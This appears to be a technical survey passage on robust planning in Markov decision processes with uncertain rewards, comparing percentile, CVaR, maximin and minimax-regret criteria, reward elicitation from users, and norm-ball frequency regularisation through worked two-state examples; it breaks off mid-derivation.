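Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, ask for the highest return that the policy reaches with a chosen probability. For an uncertain reward vector $\tilde r$ and a tolerated risk $\epsilon$, the problem is

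$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q},\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\mu\cdot\tilde r\ge t)\ge1-\epsilon .$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$, the planner ignores the worst 5% of cases for its policy. This 5% probability reflects the planner's uncertainty about the reward function. $\mu$ already averages over chance events during the run.

If the rewards are jointly normal with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a policy's return is normal with mean $\mu\cdot m$ and variance $\mu^{\top}\Sigma\mu$. The problem becomes

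$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \ \mu\cdot m-z\sqrt{\mu^{\top}\Sigma\,\mu},$$

where $z$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\epsilon$ (1.645 for 5%). For $\epsilon$ below 1/2 this is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that commercial solvers handle efficiently.

In the two-state example, let $a$ and $b$ be independent and normal with means 1 and 4 and standard deviations 0.5 and 2. Going at once has the highest expected return, 4, but it has a 5% chance of earning less than 0.71. The percentile policy raises this 5th percentile to 1.17 by staying with probability 0.70 at each visit to A, and its expected return is 2.92. The agent randomises even though it has no opponent, because errors in $a$ and $b$ partly cancel when the return depends on both.

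The normal case is again a maximin problem. The objective is the lowest return over an ellipsoid of rewards centred on $m$, whose size depends on $z$. With two unknown rewards and $\epsilon=0.05$, this ellipsoid contains the true reward with probability only 74%. An ellipsoid that contained it with probability 95% would be about 1.5 times as wide. The smaller ellipsoid is enough for the percentile criterion because the 95% guarantee has to hold only for each policy separately, not for all policies at once.

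Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, object that this method requires knowing the exact reward distribution and that the formula doesn't hold for distributions in general. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) extends the cone program to elliptically symmetric distributions, a family that includes the normal. Ruan and colleagues allow the true distribution to differ from an elliptical one by a limited Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. They prove that the planner can guard against all such distributions by solving the original problem with a smaller $\epsilon$.

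Other distributions can make the problem much harder. In the one-state problem, suppose $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equally likely, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=1/2$. Always playing $a_1$ earns 10 with probability 1/2, and so does always playing $a_2$, but an even mixture of the two earns only 5. The objective is therefore not concave, and a solver can stop at a policy that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Delage and Mannor describe some forms of their problem as efficiently solvable and others as "highly intractable", and Brown and colleagues cite them for the result that the general problem is NP-hard. For a finite set of possible parameters, Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019) use mixed-integer programs in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, because the planner in effect has to choose which possibilities to ignore.

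### Conditional value at risk

The percentile in the previous criterion is also known as the value at risk. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in the cases that fall below it. With $\alpha=0.99$, for example, it is the average over the worst 1% of cases. Brown and colleagues combine it with the expected return:

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mu\cdot\tilde r]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[\mu\cdot\tilde r].$$

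They assume that the planner has a prior or posterior distribution over rewards and can draw samples from it. For samples $r_1,\dots,r_N$ with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[\mu\cdot\tilde r]=\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma-\frac1{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i\max(0,\ \sigma-\mu\cdot r_i)\Big).$$

To obtain a linear program, we replace each $\max(0,\sigma-\mu\cdot r_i)$ with a variable $w_i$ and require $w_i\ge0$ and $w_i\ge\sigma-\mu\cdot r_i$. The program maximises over $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $w$ together.

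The dual form of the CVaR expresses it as a worst case:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[\mu\cdot\tilde r]=\min_q\ \sum_i q_i\,(\mu\cdot r_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_iq_i=1,\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{p_i}{1-\alpha}.$$

The adversary can change the probabilities of the samples, but at $\alpha=0.99$ it can't make any of them more than 100 times as likely. At $\alpha=0$ it can't change anything, so the criterion is the expected return. When $1-\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest $p_i$, the adversary can put all the probability on any one sample, so the criterion is maximin over the list.

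Between these extremes, an average over bad cases can hide a very bad one. Suppose that in the two-state example $(a,b)$ is $(1,4)$ with probability 0.8, and $(1.5,0)$ or $(0,3)$ with probability 0.1 each. Going at once earns 4, 0 and 3 in the three cases, so the average over its worst fifth is 1.5. The maximin policy earns 3, 1.5 and 1.5, so its worst fifth has the same average. Expected return breaks the tie in favour of going at once, 3.5 to 2.7, even though that policy earns nothing under $(1.5,0)$.

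Brown and colleagues tested their criterion on another machine-replacement problem, with four stages of wear and a discount factor of 0.95. The cost of doing nothing has a gamma distribution with a low mean and a tail that gets heavier as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions and used $\alpha=0.99$, so the CVaR is the average over the 20 worst. At $\lambda=1$ the policy never replaces parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. At $\lambda=0$ it sometimes replaces them in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ greatly improved the CVaR for a small loss of expected return. They measured both with the same kind of distribution they had planned for, so the experiment doesn't show how the policies would do if the prior were wrong.

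Brown and colleagues object that the value at risk ignores how bad the cases beyond the percentile are. Ruan and colleagues defend it, arguing that it is easier to estimate from limited data than the CVaR, which depends on a few extreme samples. They drew 1,000 rewards for each of two actions, one of which was better by a fixed amount, and checked how often each measure identified the better action. The value at risk did so more reliably when the distribution had heavy tails.

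In their main experiments, Ruan and colleagues compared worst-case policies with several softer criteria, using between 100 and 500 sampled rewards. On randomly generated MDPs, the worst-case policies performed poorly in most instances, both on average and at the 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles. Their own criterion, which combines the mean and the value at risk and allows for errors in the distribution, performed best. This supports the criticism that worst-case policies are too conservative for a planner who has samples and cares about means and percentiles. The comparison didn't include the lowest return over a reward set, which is what a maximin policy is designed to maximise.

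## Rewards elicited from a user: maximin compared with minimax regret

If the reward describes a user's preferences, the planner can ask the user about it. Regan and Boutilier let $R$ contain every reward function consistent with the user's answers so far. The planner computes a policy for this set and asks another question if the policy is not yet good enough. For both steps, Regan and Boutilier evaluate policies by minimax regret instead of the security level.

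### The regret of a policy

The regret of a policy under a reward $r$ is the difference between the best return attainable under $r$ and the policy's own return. A minimax regret policy makes the largest regret over $R$ as small as possible:

$$\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \max_{r\in R}\ \Big(\max_{\nu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \nu\cdot r-\mu\cdot r\Big).$$

If the minimax regret is $\delta$, no other policy can have an expected return more than $\delta$ above that of the minimax-regret policy, whichever reward in $R$ is true. The statistician Leonard Savage described the minimax regret criterion in 1954 without endorsing it.

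In the two-state example, let $a=1$ be known and let $b$ lie between 1 and 10. An agent that stays with frequency $x$ earns $x+b(1-x/2)$, and the best attainable return is $\max(2,b)$. For a fixed $x$, the regret is convex in $b$, so it is largest at one end of the range. The regret is $1-x/2$ at $b=1$ and $4x$ at $b=10$. The maximum regret is smallest where these are equal, at $x=2/9$, which means staying with probability 0.2 at each visit to A.

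| Policy | Return if $b=1$ | Return if $b=10$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay (maximin) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Stay with probability 0.2 (minimax regret) | 10/9 | 82/9 | 8/9 |
| Go at once | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The maximin policy earns 8/9 more than the minimax regret policy if $b=1$ and about 7.1 less if $b=10$. If these were the only two possible values of $b$, the minimax regret policy would earn more on average whenever $b=10$ had a probability above 1/9. But a planner who trusted such a probability would do even better by going at once, so the minimax regret mixture is only attractive to someone who has no probabilities. Its largest regret is also only slightly lower than that of going at once, which is 1.

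### Shifting or rescaling one candidate

Minimax regret is equivalent to maximin after subtracting a constant from each candidate reward so that its best policy earns 0. Each policy's return under that reward then equals minus its regret. The subtraction also removes any constant previously added to one candidate, which can change a maximin policy, as shown earlier.

Suppose only $b=1$ and $b=10$ are possible, and subtract 4.5 from every entry of the reward function with $b=10$. The returns become $1+x/2$ and $1-4x$, so the maximin planner switches from always staying to going at once. The order of the policies under each reward hasn't changed, and the minimax regret planner still stays with probability 0.2.

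Rescaling affects both criteria. If we halve the reward function with $b=10$ instead, the regret under it falls to $2x$ and the minimax regret planner stays with probability 1/3. The maximin planner equates $1+x/2$ with $5-2x$ and stays with probability 8/9.

### Computing the minimax regret policy

For a short list of candidate rewards, the planner can find the best return under each by solving an ordinary MDP. A single linear program then minimises $\delta$, subject to the flow constraints and the constraint that regret under each candidate is at most $\delta$. Because regret is convex in $r$, the same program would work for a polytope if it included every corner, but there are usually far too many corners.

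Regan and Boutilier therefore add constraints only when they need them, using Benders' decomposition as in the sensor problem:

1. Solve the master program, which minimises $\delta$ subject to the flow constraints and to $\nu_i\cdot r_i-\mu\cdot r_i\le\delta$ for every pair $(\nu_i,r_i)$ found so far.
2. For the resulting $\mu$, find the reward $r\in R$ and the policy $\nu$ that give the largest regret.
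3. If this regret equals $\delta$, stop. Otherwise add the new pair to the master program and repeat.

The master program's value is a lower bound on the minimax regret, and the regret from step 2 is an upper bound. In the two-state example, the master program starts with the constraint for $b=10$, which is $4x\le\delta$, and returns $x=0$ and $\delta=0$. Step 2 finds a regret of 1 at $b=1$ and adds the constraint $1-x/2\le\delta$. The next solution is $x=2/9$ with $\delta=8/9$, and no reward gives this policy a regret above $8/9$.

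The difficult part is step 2. When a maximin adversary faces a fixed policy, it minimises the linear function $\mu\cdot r$. Here the adversary maximises the best attainable return minus $\mu\cdot r$, which is convex in $r$ and can have a local maximum at many corners. The adversary's program for maximin also contained the best return, but it minimised it, so the constraints $v(s)\ge\dots$ were enough. Now the objective pushes $v$ up, and something has to stop each $v(s)$ from exceeding the value of the best action. Regan and Boutilier do this with a mixed-integer program, which in this report's notation is

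$$\max_{r,v,I}\ \sum_s p_0(s)v(s)-\mu\cdot r$$

subject to $r\in R$ and, for all $s$ and $a$,

$$v(s)\le r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)v(s')+M(s,a)\big(1-I(s,a)\big),\qquad \sum_a I(s,a)=1,\qquad I(s,a)\in\{0,1\}.$$

The variable $I(s,a)$ is 1 for the action that the adversary's policy takes in $s$. For every other action, the large number $M(s,a)$ makes the constraint irrelevant. Each state-action pair has its own binary variable, so the solver may have to try a great many combinations.

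No formulation is likely to remove this difficulty entirely. Xu and Mannor proved in *Parametric Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2009) that computing a minimax regret policy is NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain. A maximin policy for the same polytope of rewards can be computed with one linear program. Lutz, Vos and colleagues prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) that minimising the maximum regret is NP-hard even for a finite list of candidate MDPs, but they require deterministic policies and let the transitions differ between candidates. With known transitions and randomised policies, a minimax regret policy for a finite list of rewards is still easy to compute.

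Regan and Boutilier also tried dropping the requirement that $I$ be 0 or 1, which turns step 2 into a linear program. They take the reward from its solution and solve an ordinary MDP to find the true regret under that reward. In random tests, the error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average. But the method can miss the worst reward, so the resulting value is only a lower bound on the minimax regret.

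### Why working backwards state by state fails

Robust planners often let the adversary choose afresh at each step to allow dynamic programming. Regan and Boutilier rejected this for regret because it gives the adversary too much power. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, disagree when the uncertain parameters are independent. They split a policy's regret into contributions from each step, let the adversary pick the worst parameters for each contribution, and claim that the result is exact.

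The two-state example contradicts this claim, although it has only one uncertain number. Each "stay" contributes 4 to the regret if $b=10$ and nothing if $b=1$, while "go" contributes 1 if $b=1$ and nothing if $b=10$. An adversary who can respond to each action chooses $b=10$ after "stay" and $b=1$ after "go", for a total regret of

$$4x+\left(1-\tfrac{x}{2}\right).$$

This is smallest at $x=0$, so the method selects going at once and computes a regret of 1. The true minimax regret is 8/9. Independent parameters don't help, because each step's contribution depends on the best return attainable afterwards, which depends on rewards in other states.

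Rigter and colleagues acknowledge the problem for parameters that depend on one another. In that case they make the adversary keep each choice for $n$ steps, which reduces the overestimate but takes longer to compute. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that when the transitions are also uncertain, deciding whether a given policy's largest regret is below a threshold is coNP-hard. This holds even in rectangular sets, where the policy's security level is easy to compute.

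### Bound queries

Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and a lower bound on each reward and ask the user questions of the form "Is $r(s,a)$ at least $t$?" The user can answer without putting a number on the reward. If the worst outcome has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the question becomes a choice between getting the outcome of $(s,a)$ for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $t$ and the worst otherwise. This method, called a standard gamble, also gives all the candidate rewards the same zero and unit.

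The planner always sets $t$ to the midpoint of the interval, so either answer halves it. Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the reward with the widest interval. "Current solution" multiplies each interval's width by the frequency of its state-action pair, using the larger of the frequencies under the minimax regret policy and the adversary's policy, and picks the reward with the largest product. Under this second rule, the planner doesn't ask about a reward with a wide interval if neither policy ever visits its state-action pair.

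In the two-state example, the only unknown is $b$, and the agent's policy and the adversary's both visit B. The planner asks the user whether $b$ is at least 5.5. If so, going at once is optimal for every remaining reward and the planner can stop. If not, the largest regret falls from 8/9 to 7/9, and the planner next asks whether $b$ is at least 3.25.

The same rule applied to the maximin policy uses only that policy's frequencies. An agent that always stays never visits B, so the weight on $b$ is zero and the planner has no reason to ask about $b$. The agent could stay in A forever even though the user would have said that B was worth 10.

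### What the experiments found

Regan and Boutilier tested four procedures, pairing each criterion with each rule for choosing questions. They used 20 random MDPs with a discount factor of 0.95. Each MDP had 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered from a hidden true reward function.

Minimax regret with the current-solution rule found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions mainly served to prove optimality. By the end, the total width of the intervals was still 67.8% of its original value, because most of the rewards didn't matter to the choice of policy. With the same criterion, the rule of halving the largest gap cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

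The policies chosen by minimax regret were also much closer to optimal under the true reward than the maximin policies. More surprisingly, they had higher security levels than the policies from either maximin procedure, except at the very start. The difference comes from better questions, since for the same set $R$ no policy can have a higher security level than the maximin policy. A planner who wants a guarantee could therefore choose questions by regret and then compute a maximin policy from the answers, which would guarantee at least as much as the minimax regret policy.

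The second test allocated three units of computing resources between two servers. It had 90 states and 10 actions, and each answer about a server's needs would take heavy simulation in practice. After 200 questions, both the minimax regret and the true regret were almost zero. The planner's questions had covered 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, compared with 68% for maximin with the current-solution rule. The planner used the faster approximation, so its minimax regret figures could be too low, but the true regret figures don't have this problem.

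These results are good evidence for choosing questions by regret, but the tests put maximin at a disadvantage. All the intervals were independent, so upper bounds had no effect on the maximin policy, and an answer of "no" could never change it. When rewards are linked, a "no" can change the policy. The simulated users also never made mistakes. One wrong answer can exclude the true reward from $R$, and then neither criterion's guarantee holds. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

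### Searching only the policies that could be optimal

The NP-hardness result led Regan and Boutilier to look for structure that makes the adversary's problem easier (*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, 2010). They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward in $R$. The adversary compares the planner's policy with the best policy for some reward, so it only needs to consider nondominated policies for that comparison.

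Given a complete list $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_K$ of the deterministic ones, the duality argument used for maximin produces a linear program. It minimises $\delta$ over $\mu$, $\delta$ and weights $y_i$, subject to the flow constraints, $\mu\ge0$ and

$$C^{\top}y_i=\mu-\nu_i,\qquad -d\cdot y_i\le\delta,\qquad y_i\ge0\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,K.$$

Xu and Mannor had proposed a similar program, which took over 100 seconds in tests with more than 1,000 policies on the list. Regan and Boutilier instead keep the master program and solve step 2 with a small linear program for each $\nu_i$, which finds the reward that gives $\nu_i$ the largest advantage over $\mu$. On MDPs with 3 to 7 states, this approach was about ten times faster than the mixed-integer method.

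To build the list, the πWitness algorithm changes one action in one state of a known policy and looks for a reward in $R$ under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds the optimal policy for that reward. The list is complete when no such change yields a reward of this kind. The running time is polynomial in the length of the list, so minimax regret is easy to compute for any class of problems with few nondominated policies.

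How long the list gets depends mainly on the number of unknown reward parameters. With 64 states, Regan and Boutilier obtained these averages over 20 random problems:

| Unknown parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The method therefore suits large problems whose rewards depend on a few features, but not problems with a separate unknown reward for every state-action pair.

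*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* gives a faster way to find the list, by moving between the regions of $R$ in which different policies are optimal. The algorithm reverses one of the inequalities that define the current region, looks for a reward just across that border, and solves the MDP for that reward. πWitness compares each changed policy with the whole list, so its linear programs grow as it runs. The traversal uses only the current region's inequalities, and its running time is linear in the number of nondominated policies.

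There can be up to $|A|^{|S|}$ policies to find, so even linear time can be too long, and both algorithms can be stopped early. If under every reward in $R$ some policy on the partial list comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, the computed minimax regret is at most $\varepsilon$ too low. Regan and Boutilier prove that the resulting policy's largest regret is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the minimum. This bound can be tightened to $\varepsilon$, because the policy's largest regret is at most the computed value plus $\varepsilon$, and the computed value is no higher than the true minimum.

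On problems with 64 states and about 10,700 nondominated policies, an approximate version of the traversal brought the relative error below 10% in 19 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for πWitness. However, it collected 575 policies, compared with 56 for πWitness, and longer lists slow each later regret computation.

### Updating the list between questions

Each answer shrinks $R$, and some policies on the list are no longer optimal for any remaining reward. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, replace these policies with new ones while waiting for the user's next answer. They find the new policies with an algorithm that also bounds $\varepsilon$. The list divides $R$ into regions according to which listed policy is best, and in each region the shortfall from the best attainable return is convex in the reward. The largest shortfall is therefore at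 a corner of some region, and the algorithm adds the optimal policy for the reward at that corner.

They tested this on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. The system can give increasingly intrusive prompts or call a caregiver, and the caregiver has to say how these compare with the value of independence and of finishing the task. The model had 12 unknown reward parameters. They limited the list to less than 5% of the nondominated policies to keep each regret computation under a second. The planner had ten seconds to update the list between questions.

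With updating, the planner needed about 12 questions to cut its upper bound on regret to 20% of the initial value and about 60 to find the optimal policy. With a fixed list, it needed almost 35 questions to reach 20%, and after about 40 the bound stalled at 18% because the error from the missing policies remained.

### Guaranteed return or small regret

The main argument for regret is that, as Engelen and colleagues point out, the worst-case value does not distinguish a bad policy from a situation that is bad for every policy. If all policies earn almost nothing under one reward, maximin can select a policy for a tiny improvement there and ignore large differences under other rewards. This matters especially for an assistant that works for a user, since the user will judge it by what it could have achieved.

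But some planners need a certain level of return, regardless of what other policies could have earned. If the agent in the two-state example has to earn 2 on average to cover a fixed cost, always staying is the only policy that guarantees it. The minimax regret policy can earn only 10/9, which is too little even if its regret is small. Maximin also fits the sensor problem better, because that opponent wants the robot to be seen and doesn't care how well another path would have done.

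Another drawback of regret is that it can depend on options the planner never uses. Suppose again that $b$ is either 1 or 10, and add a third action in A that leads permanently to a new state C. Going there at once returns 6 if $b=1$ but $-50$ if $b=10$. The planner never takes this action under either criterion, but it raises the best return at $b=1$ from 2 to 6. The regret at $b=1$ is then $5-x/2$, and the minimax regret planner stays with probability 5/7 instead of 0.2. The maximin policy doesn't change.

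If the user can answer just before the run starts, the planner can avoid much of this conflict by preparing more than one policy. Lutz and colleagues find that in their benchmarks the second policy reduces regret more than any later one, often to nearly zero. In the original two-state example, preparing "always stay" and "go at once" eliminates regret.

A planner who can't wait for an answer can still minimise regret subject to a minimum guaranteed return. This adds only linear constraints to the master program. In the original example, a guarantee of $g$ between 10/9 and 2 requires $x\ge2(g-1)$, so the largest regret is $8(g-1)$. Raising the guarantee from 10/9 to 1.5 therefore increases the largest regret from 8/9 to 4.

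## Rewards within a fixed distance of an estimate

Sometimes a planner has only an estimate of the reward and a rough idea of how wrong it could be. It can then let $R$ contain every reward function within a distance $\alpha$ of the nominal reward $\hat r$:

$$R=\{r:\ \|r-\hat r\|_p\le\alpha\},\qquad \|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{s,a}|\delta(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

When $p=2$, the distance is Euclidean and $R$ is a ball around $\hat r$. The radius limits the total error over all state-action pairs, so the more an adversary lowers one reward, the less it can lower the others.

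### A penalty on the frequencies

Write the true reward as $\hat r+\delta$. A policy with frequencies $\mu$ then earns $\mu\cdot\hat r+\mu\cdot\delta$, and the adversary wants the second term as low as possible. Hölder's inequality limits the damage:

$$|\mu\cdot\delta|\ \le\ \|\mu\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p\ \le\ \alpha\,\|\mu\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

The norm with exponent $q$ is called the dual norm. For $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the adversary reaches the limit with the reward

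$$r_\mu(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\|\mu\|_q}\Big)^{q-1}.$$

Since $(q-1)p=q$, these reductions have a $p$-norm of exactly $\alpha$, and multiplying them by the frequencies and adding up gives $\alpha\|\mu\|_q$. The security level is therefore

$$\min_{r\in R}\ \mu\cdot r=\mu\cdot\hat r-\alpha\,\|\mu\|_q .$$

Gadot and colleagues derive both formulas and call the penalty frequency regularisation. The penalty favours policies that spread their visits. Every policy's frequencies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and for a fixed sum the Euclidean norm is largest when all visits go to one pair and smallest when all pairs are visited equally. With $n$ pairs, the largest norm is $\sqrt n$ times the smallest, although the flow constraints usually rule out both extremes.

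The exponent $p$ determines how much a policy gains by spreading its visits across state-action pairs. If $p$ is infinite, the dual norm is the sum of the frequencies, which is the same for all policies, so the nominal policy is maximin. If $p=1$, the dual norm is the largest single frequency, because the adversary does the most damage by lowering only the reward of the most visited pair.

The security level is concave in $\mu$, so a planner who knows the transitions can maximise it directly, using a linear program for $p=1$ and a second-order cone program for $p=2$.

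### The two-state example with a Euclidean ball

Let the nominal rewards be 1 for staying, 0 for going and 4 in B, and let all three be uncertain. The frequencies are $x$, $1-x/2$ and $1-x/2$, so the security level is

$$4-x-\alpha\sqrt{\tfrac32x^2-2x+2}.$$

| Radius $\alpha$ | Best $x$ | Nominal return | Guarantee | Guarantee of going at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| $\sqrt2$ | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
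| 2 | 0.245 | 3.755 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0 | −0.24 |

The nominal policy is to go at once, and it remains maximin up to $\alpha=\sqrt2$. The worst reward for this policy lowers the reward for going and the reward in B by $\alpha/\sqrt2$ each. It leaves the reward for staying at 1, because an agent following this policy never stays. Under that worst reward, going at once earns $4-\sqrt2\,\alpha$ and always staying earns 2. The two are equal at $\alpha=\sqrt2$, and for larger $\alpha$ the agent can raise its guarantee by sometimes staying.

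At $\alpha=2$, the agent stays with probability 0.22 at each visit to A. The worst reward is about 0.61 for staying, −1.39 for going and 2.61 in B. Under this reward, always staying and going immediately both earn 1.23, so the policy and the reward form a saddle point. As $\alpha$ grows, $x$ approaches 2/3, where all three frequencies are equal and the agent stays with probability 1/2 at each visit to A.

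At $\alpha=2$, the maximin policy raises the guarantee by only 0.054 and lowers the nominal return by 0.245. A planner who gave the guarantee and the nominal return equal weight would in effect reduce the radius to 1, and would go at once.

In general, a maximin policy with frequencies $\mu^*$ has at least the security level of the nominal policy $\hat\mu$. Rearranging this gives

$$\hat\mu\cdot\hat r-\mu^*\cdot\hat r\ \le\ \alpha\big(\|\hat\mu\|_q-\|\mu^*\|_q\big),$$

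so the loss under the nominal reward can't exceed the reduction in the penalty. In the example this bound is 0.30, close to the actual loss.

### What the radius means

Using a single radius assumes that an error of one unit is equally plausible for every pair. If the reward for going is known to be 0, only the frequencies of staying and of B enter the norm. At $\alpha=2$, going at once then guarantees 2 instead of 1.17, and the agent has no reason to stay. Gadot and colleagues let the plausible error differ between pairs by putting weights $w(s,a)$ on the errors, which changes each frequency in the penalty to $\mu(s,a)/w(s,a)^{1/p}$. A high weight means the planner trusts the estimate for that pair.

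The effect of a given radius also depends on how the planner divides the world into states. Suppose we split B into two states that the agent visits alternately, each with a nominal reward of 4. An agent that goes at once behaves as before, but its unit of time in B is now split between the two states, with frequencies of 2/3 and 1/3. This lowers the norm and raises the guarantee at $\alpha=2$ to 1.51. The increase is justified if the errors in the two states are separate, but not if the planner split B only for convenience.

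Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion can justify the choice of radius. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, tolerating a 5% risk corresponds to using a Euclidean ball of radius $1.645\,\sigma$.

### Gradient ascent on the policy

For problems too large for a convex solver, Gadot and colleagues use gradient ascent. Ordinary policy iteration doesn't work here, because changing an action in one state changes the frequencies and hence the penalties in other states. Each round of their method has four steps:

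1. Compute the frequencies of the current policy.
2. Subtract the penalties to get that policy's worst reward.
3. Work out the long-term value of each action under this reward.
4. Move the action probabilities in the direction that raises the return under this reward, and project them back so that they sum to 1 in every state.

The gradient of the worst-case return can be computed with the worst reward held fixed. A small change in the policy may change the worst reward, but this has no first-order effect on the return because that reward already minimises it.

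Gadot and colleagues claim that if every state has a positive start probability, the gap to the best guarantee after $k$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/k$ for any $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. This is the same rate as for a known reward, but the constants are worse. For the Euclidean ball, they list on the order of $(|S||A|)^{5/2}|A|/\epsilon$ rounds for an error of $\epsilon$, compared with $|S||A|/\epsilon$ when the reward is known.

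The proof also has a gap when $p>2$, because it requires the gradient of the dual norm to change at a bounded rate, which fails at policies that never use some action. In a one-state problem with $p=3$, for example, the derivative contains the square root of an action's probability, which has infinite slope at zero. The proof works for $p$ up to 2, which includes the Euclidean case.

### Experiments with frequency regularisation

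Gadot and colleagues first tested the idea on random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.99. They planned with Euclidean sets of various radii, then drew 1,000 reward functions from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with correlated errors that the planner had no information about. They scored each policy by its average return over the worst 5% of draws. A single ball over all rewards gave better scores than a separate ball for each state, and its scores depended less on $\alpha$.

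Comparing the two methods at equal $\alpha$ favours the single ball. With 15 states, separate balls of radius $\alpha$ include rewards up to $\sqrt{15}\,\alpha$ from the estimate, almost four times as far as the single ball does. A fair comparison uses each method's score at its own best radius.

The larger tests used two simulated control tasks, a car that has to climb out of a valley and a four-legged robot that has to walk forward. In both, a penalty applied within a certain range, and the range changed after training. For the robot, the penalty covered positions within 1 unit of the centre line during training and between 0 and 4 units in the tests. The tests compared frequency regularisation with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and with a method trained on randomly varied ranges. Over 10 random seeds, frequency regularisation did better than both when the test range was far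 from the training range, even though it was trained only on the nominal reward.

It also beat PPO under the nominal reward. Robustness can't explain that, because no policy can outperform an optimal one under that reward. Gadot and colleagues point out that regularisation can improve average performance, so some of the advantage under changed rewards may also come from better training.

The large-scale algorithm also has a problem in how it estimates frequencies. The printed rule updates a state's estimate from the estimate for the next state, as one would for values, but the flow constraints define a state's frequency in terms of the states that lead to it. In the two-state example, B is never the first state and is followed only by itself, so the rule would drive its estimate to 0, although the true frequency is $1-x/2$. If the code follows the printed rule, these tests provide little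 evidence about the penalty derived above.

### A separate ball for each state

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, give each state its own ball of radius $\alpha_s$, so that errors in one state don't use up the budget for another. Let $\mu(s)$ be the total frequency of state $s$ and $\pi_s$ the vector of its action probabilities. The frequencies of the state's actions are $\mu(s)\,\pi_s$, so the adversary can take off

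$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\alpha_s\,\|\pi_s\|_q .$$

Each visit to $s$ now costs $\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_q$, which depends only on what the policy does in that state. The agent can lower the cost by randomising over actions, but not by dividing its time more evenly among states. With a radius of 2 throughout, the two-state example gives:

| Each radius covers | Penalty | Best $x$ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
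| one state-action pair | $\sum_{s,a}\alpha\,\mu(s,a)$ | 0 | 0 |
| one state | $\sum_s\alpha\,\mu(s)\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert_2$ | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| all rewards together | $\alpha\,\lVert\mu\rVert_2$ | 0.245 | 1.23 |

The sets get smaller from top to bottom, which is why the guarantee rises.

Dynamic programming works again when each state has a separate ball. The planner subtracts $\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_q$ at each state and otherwise proceeds as usual. Derman and colleagues measured the time saved on a 5 × 5 grid where the transitions were also uncertain. Evaluating one policy took 54.8 seconds with a numerical search for the worst model at every step and 0.02 seconds with the penalty, compared with 0.008 seconds for a known model. Much of this 2,740-fold speedup comes from avoiding a numerical search for a minimum that has a formula, so the speedup over a well-written robust planner would be smaller.

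### Entropy bonuses

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already penalise policies that concentrate on a few actions, in order to encourage exploration. They usually do this by adding a bonus for the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how random the actions are. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) shows that maximising any concave function of the frequencies is equivalent to a game against an adversary who incurs a penalty for changing the reward. A reward set is the special case in which this penalty is zero for rewards inside the set and infinite for rewards outside it.

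For entropy, a fixed reward set also works. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution over actions and let $\tau>0$ set the size of the bonus. Up to a constant, the entropy bonus is a penalty of $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $u$:

$$\tau\sum_a\pi(a \mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{u(a)} .$$

Consider all rewards $r$ that satisfy, in every state,

$$\sum_a u(a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)}{\tau}\Big)\le 1 .$$

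Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

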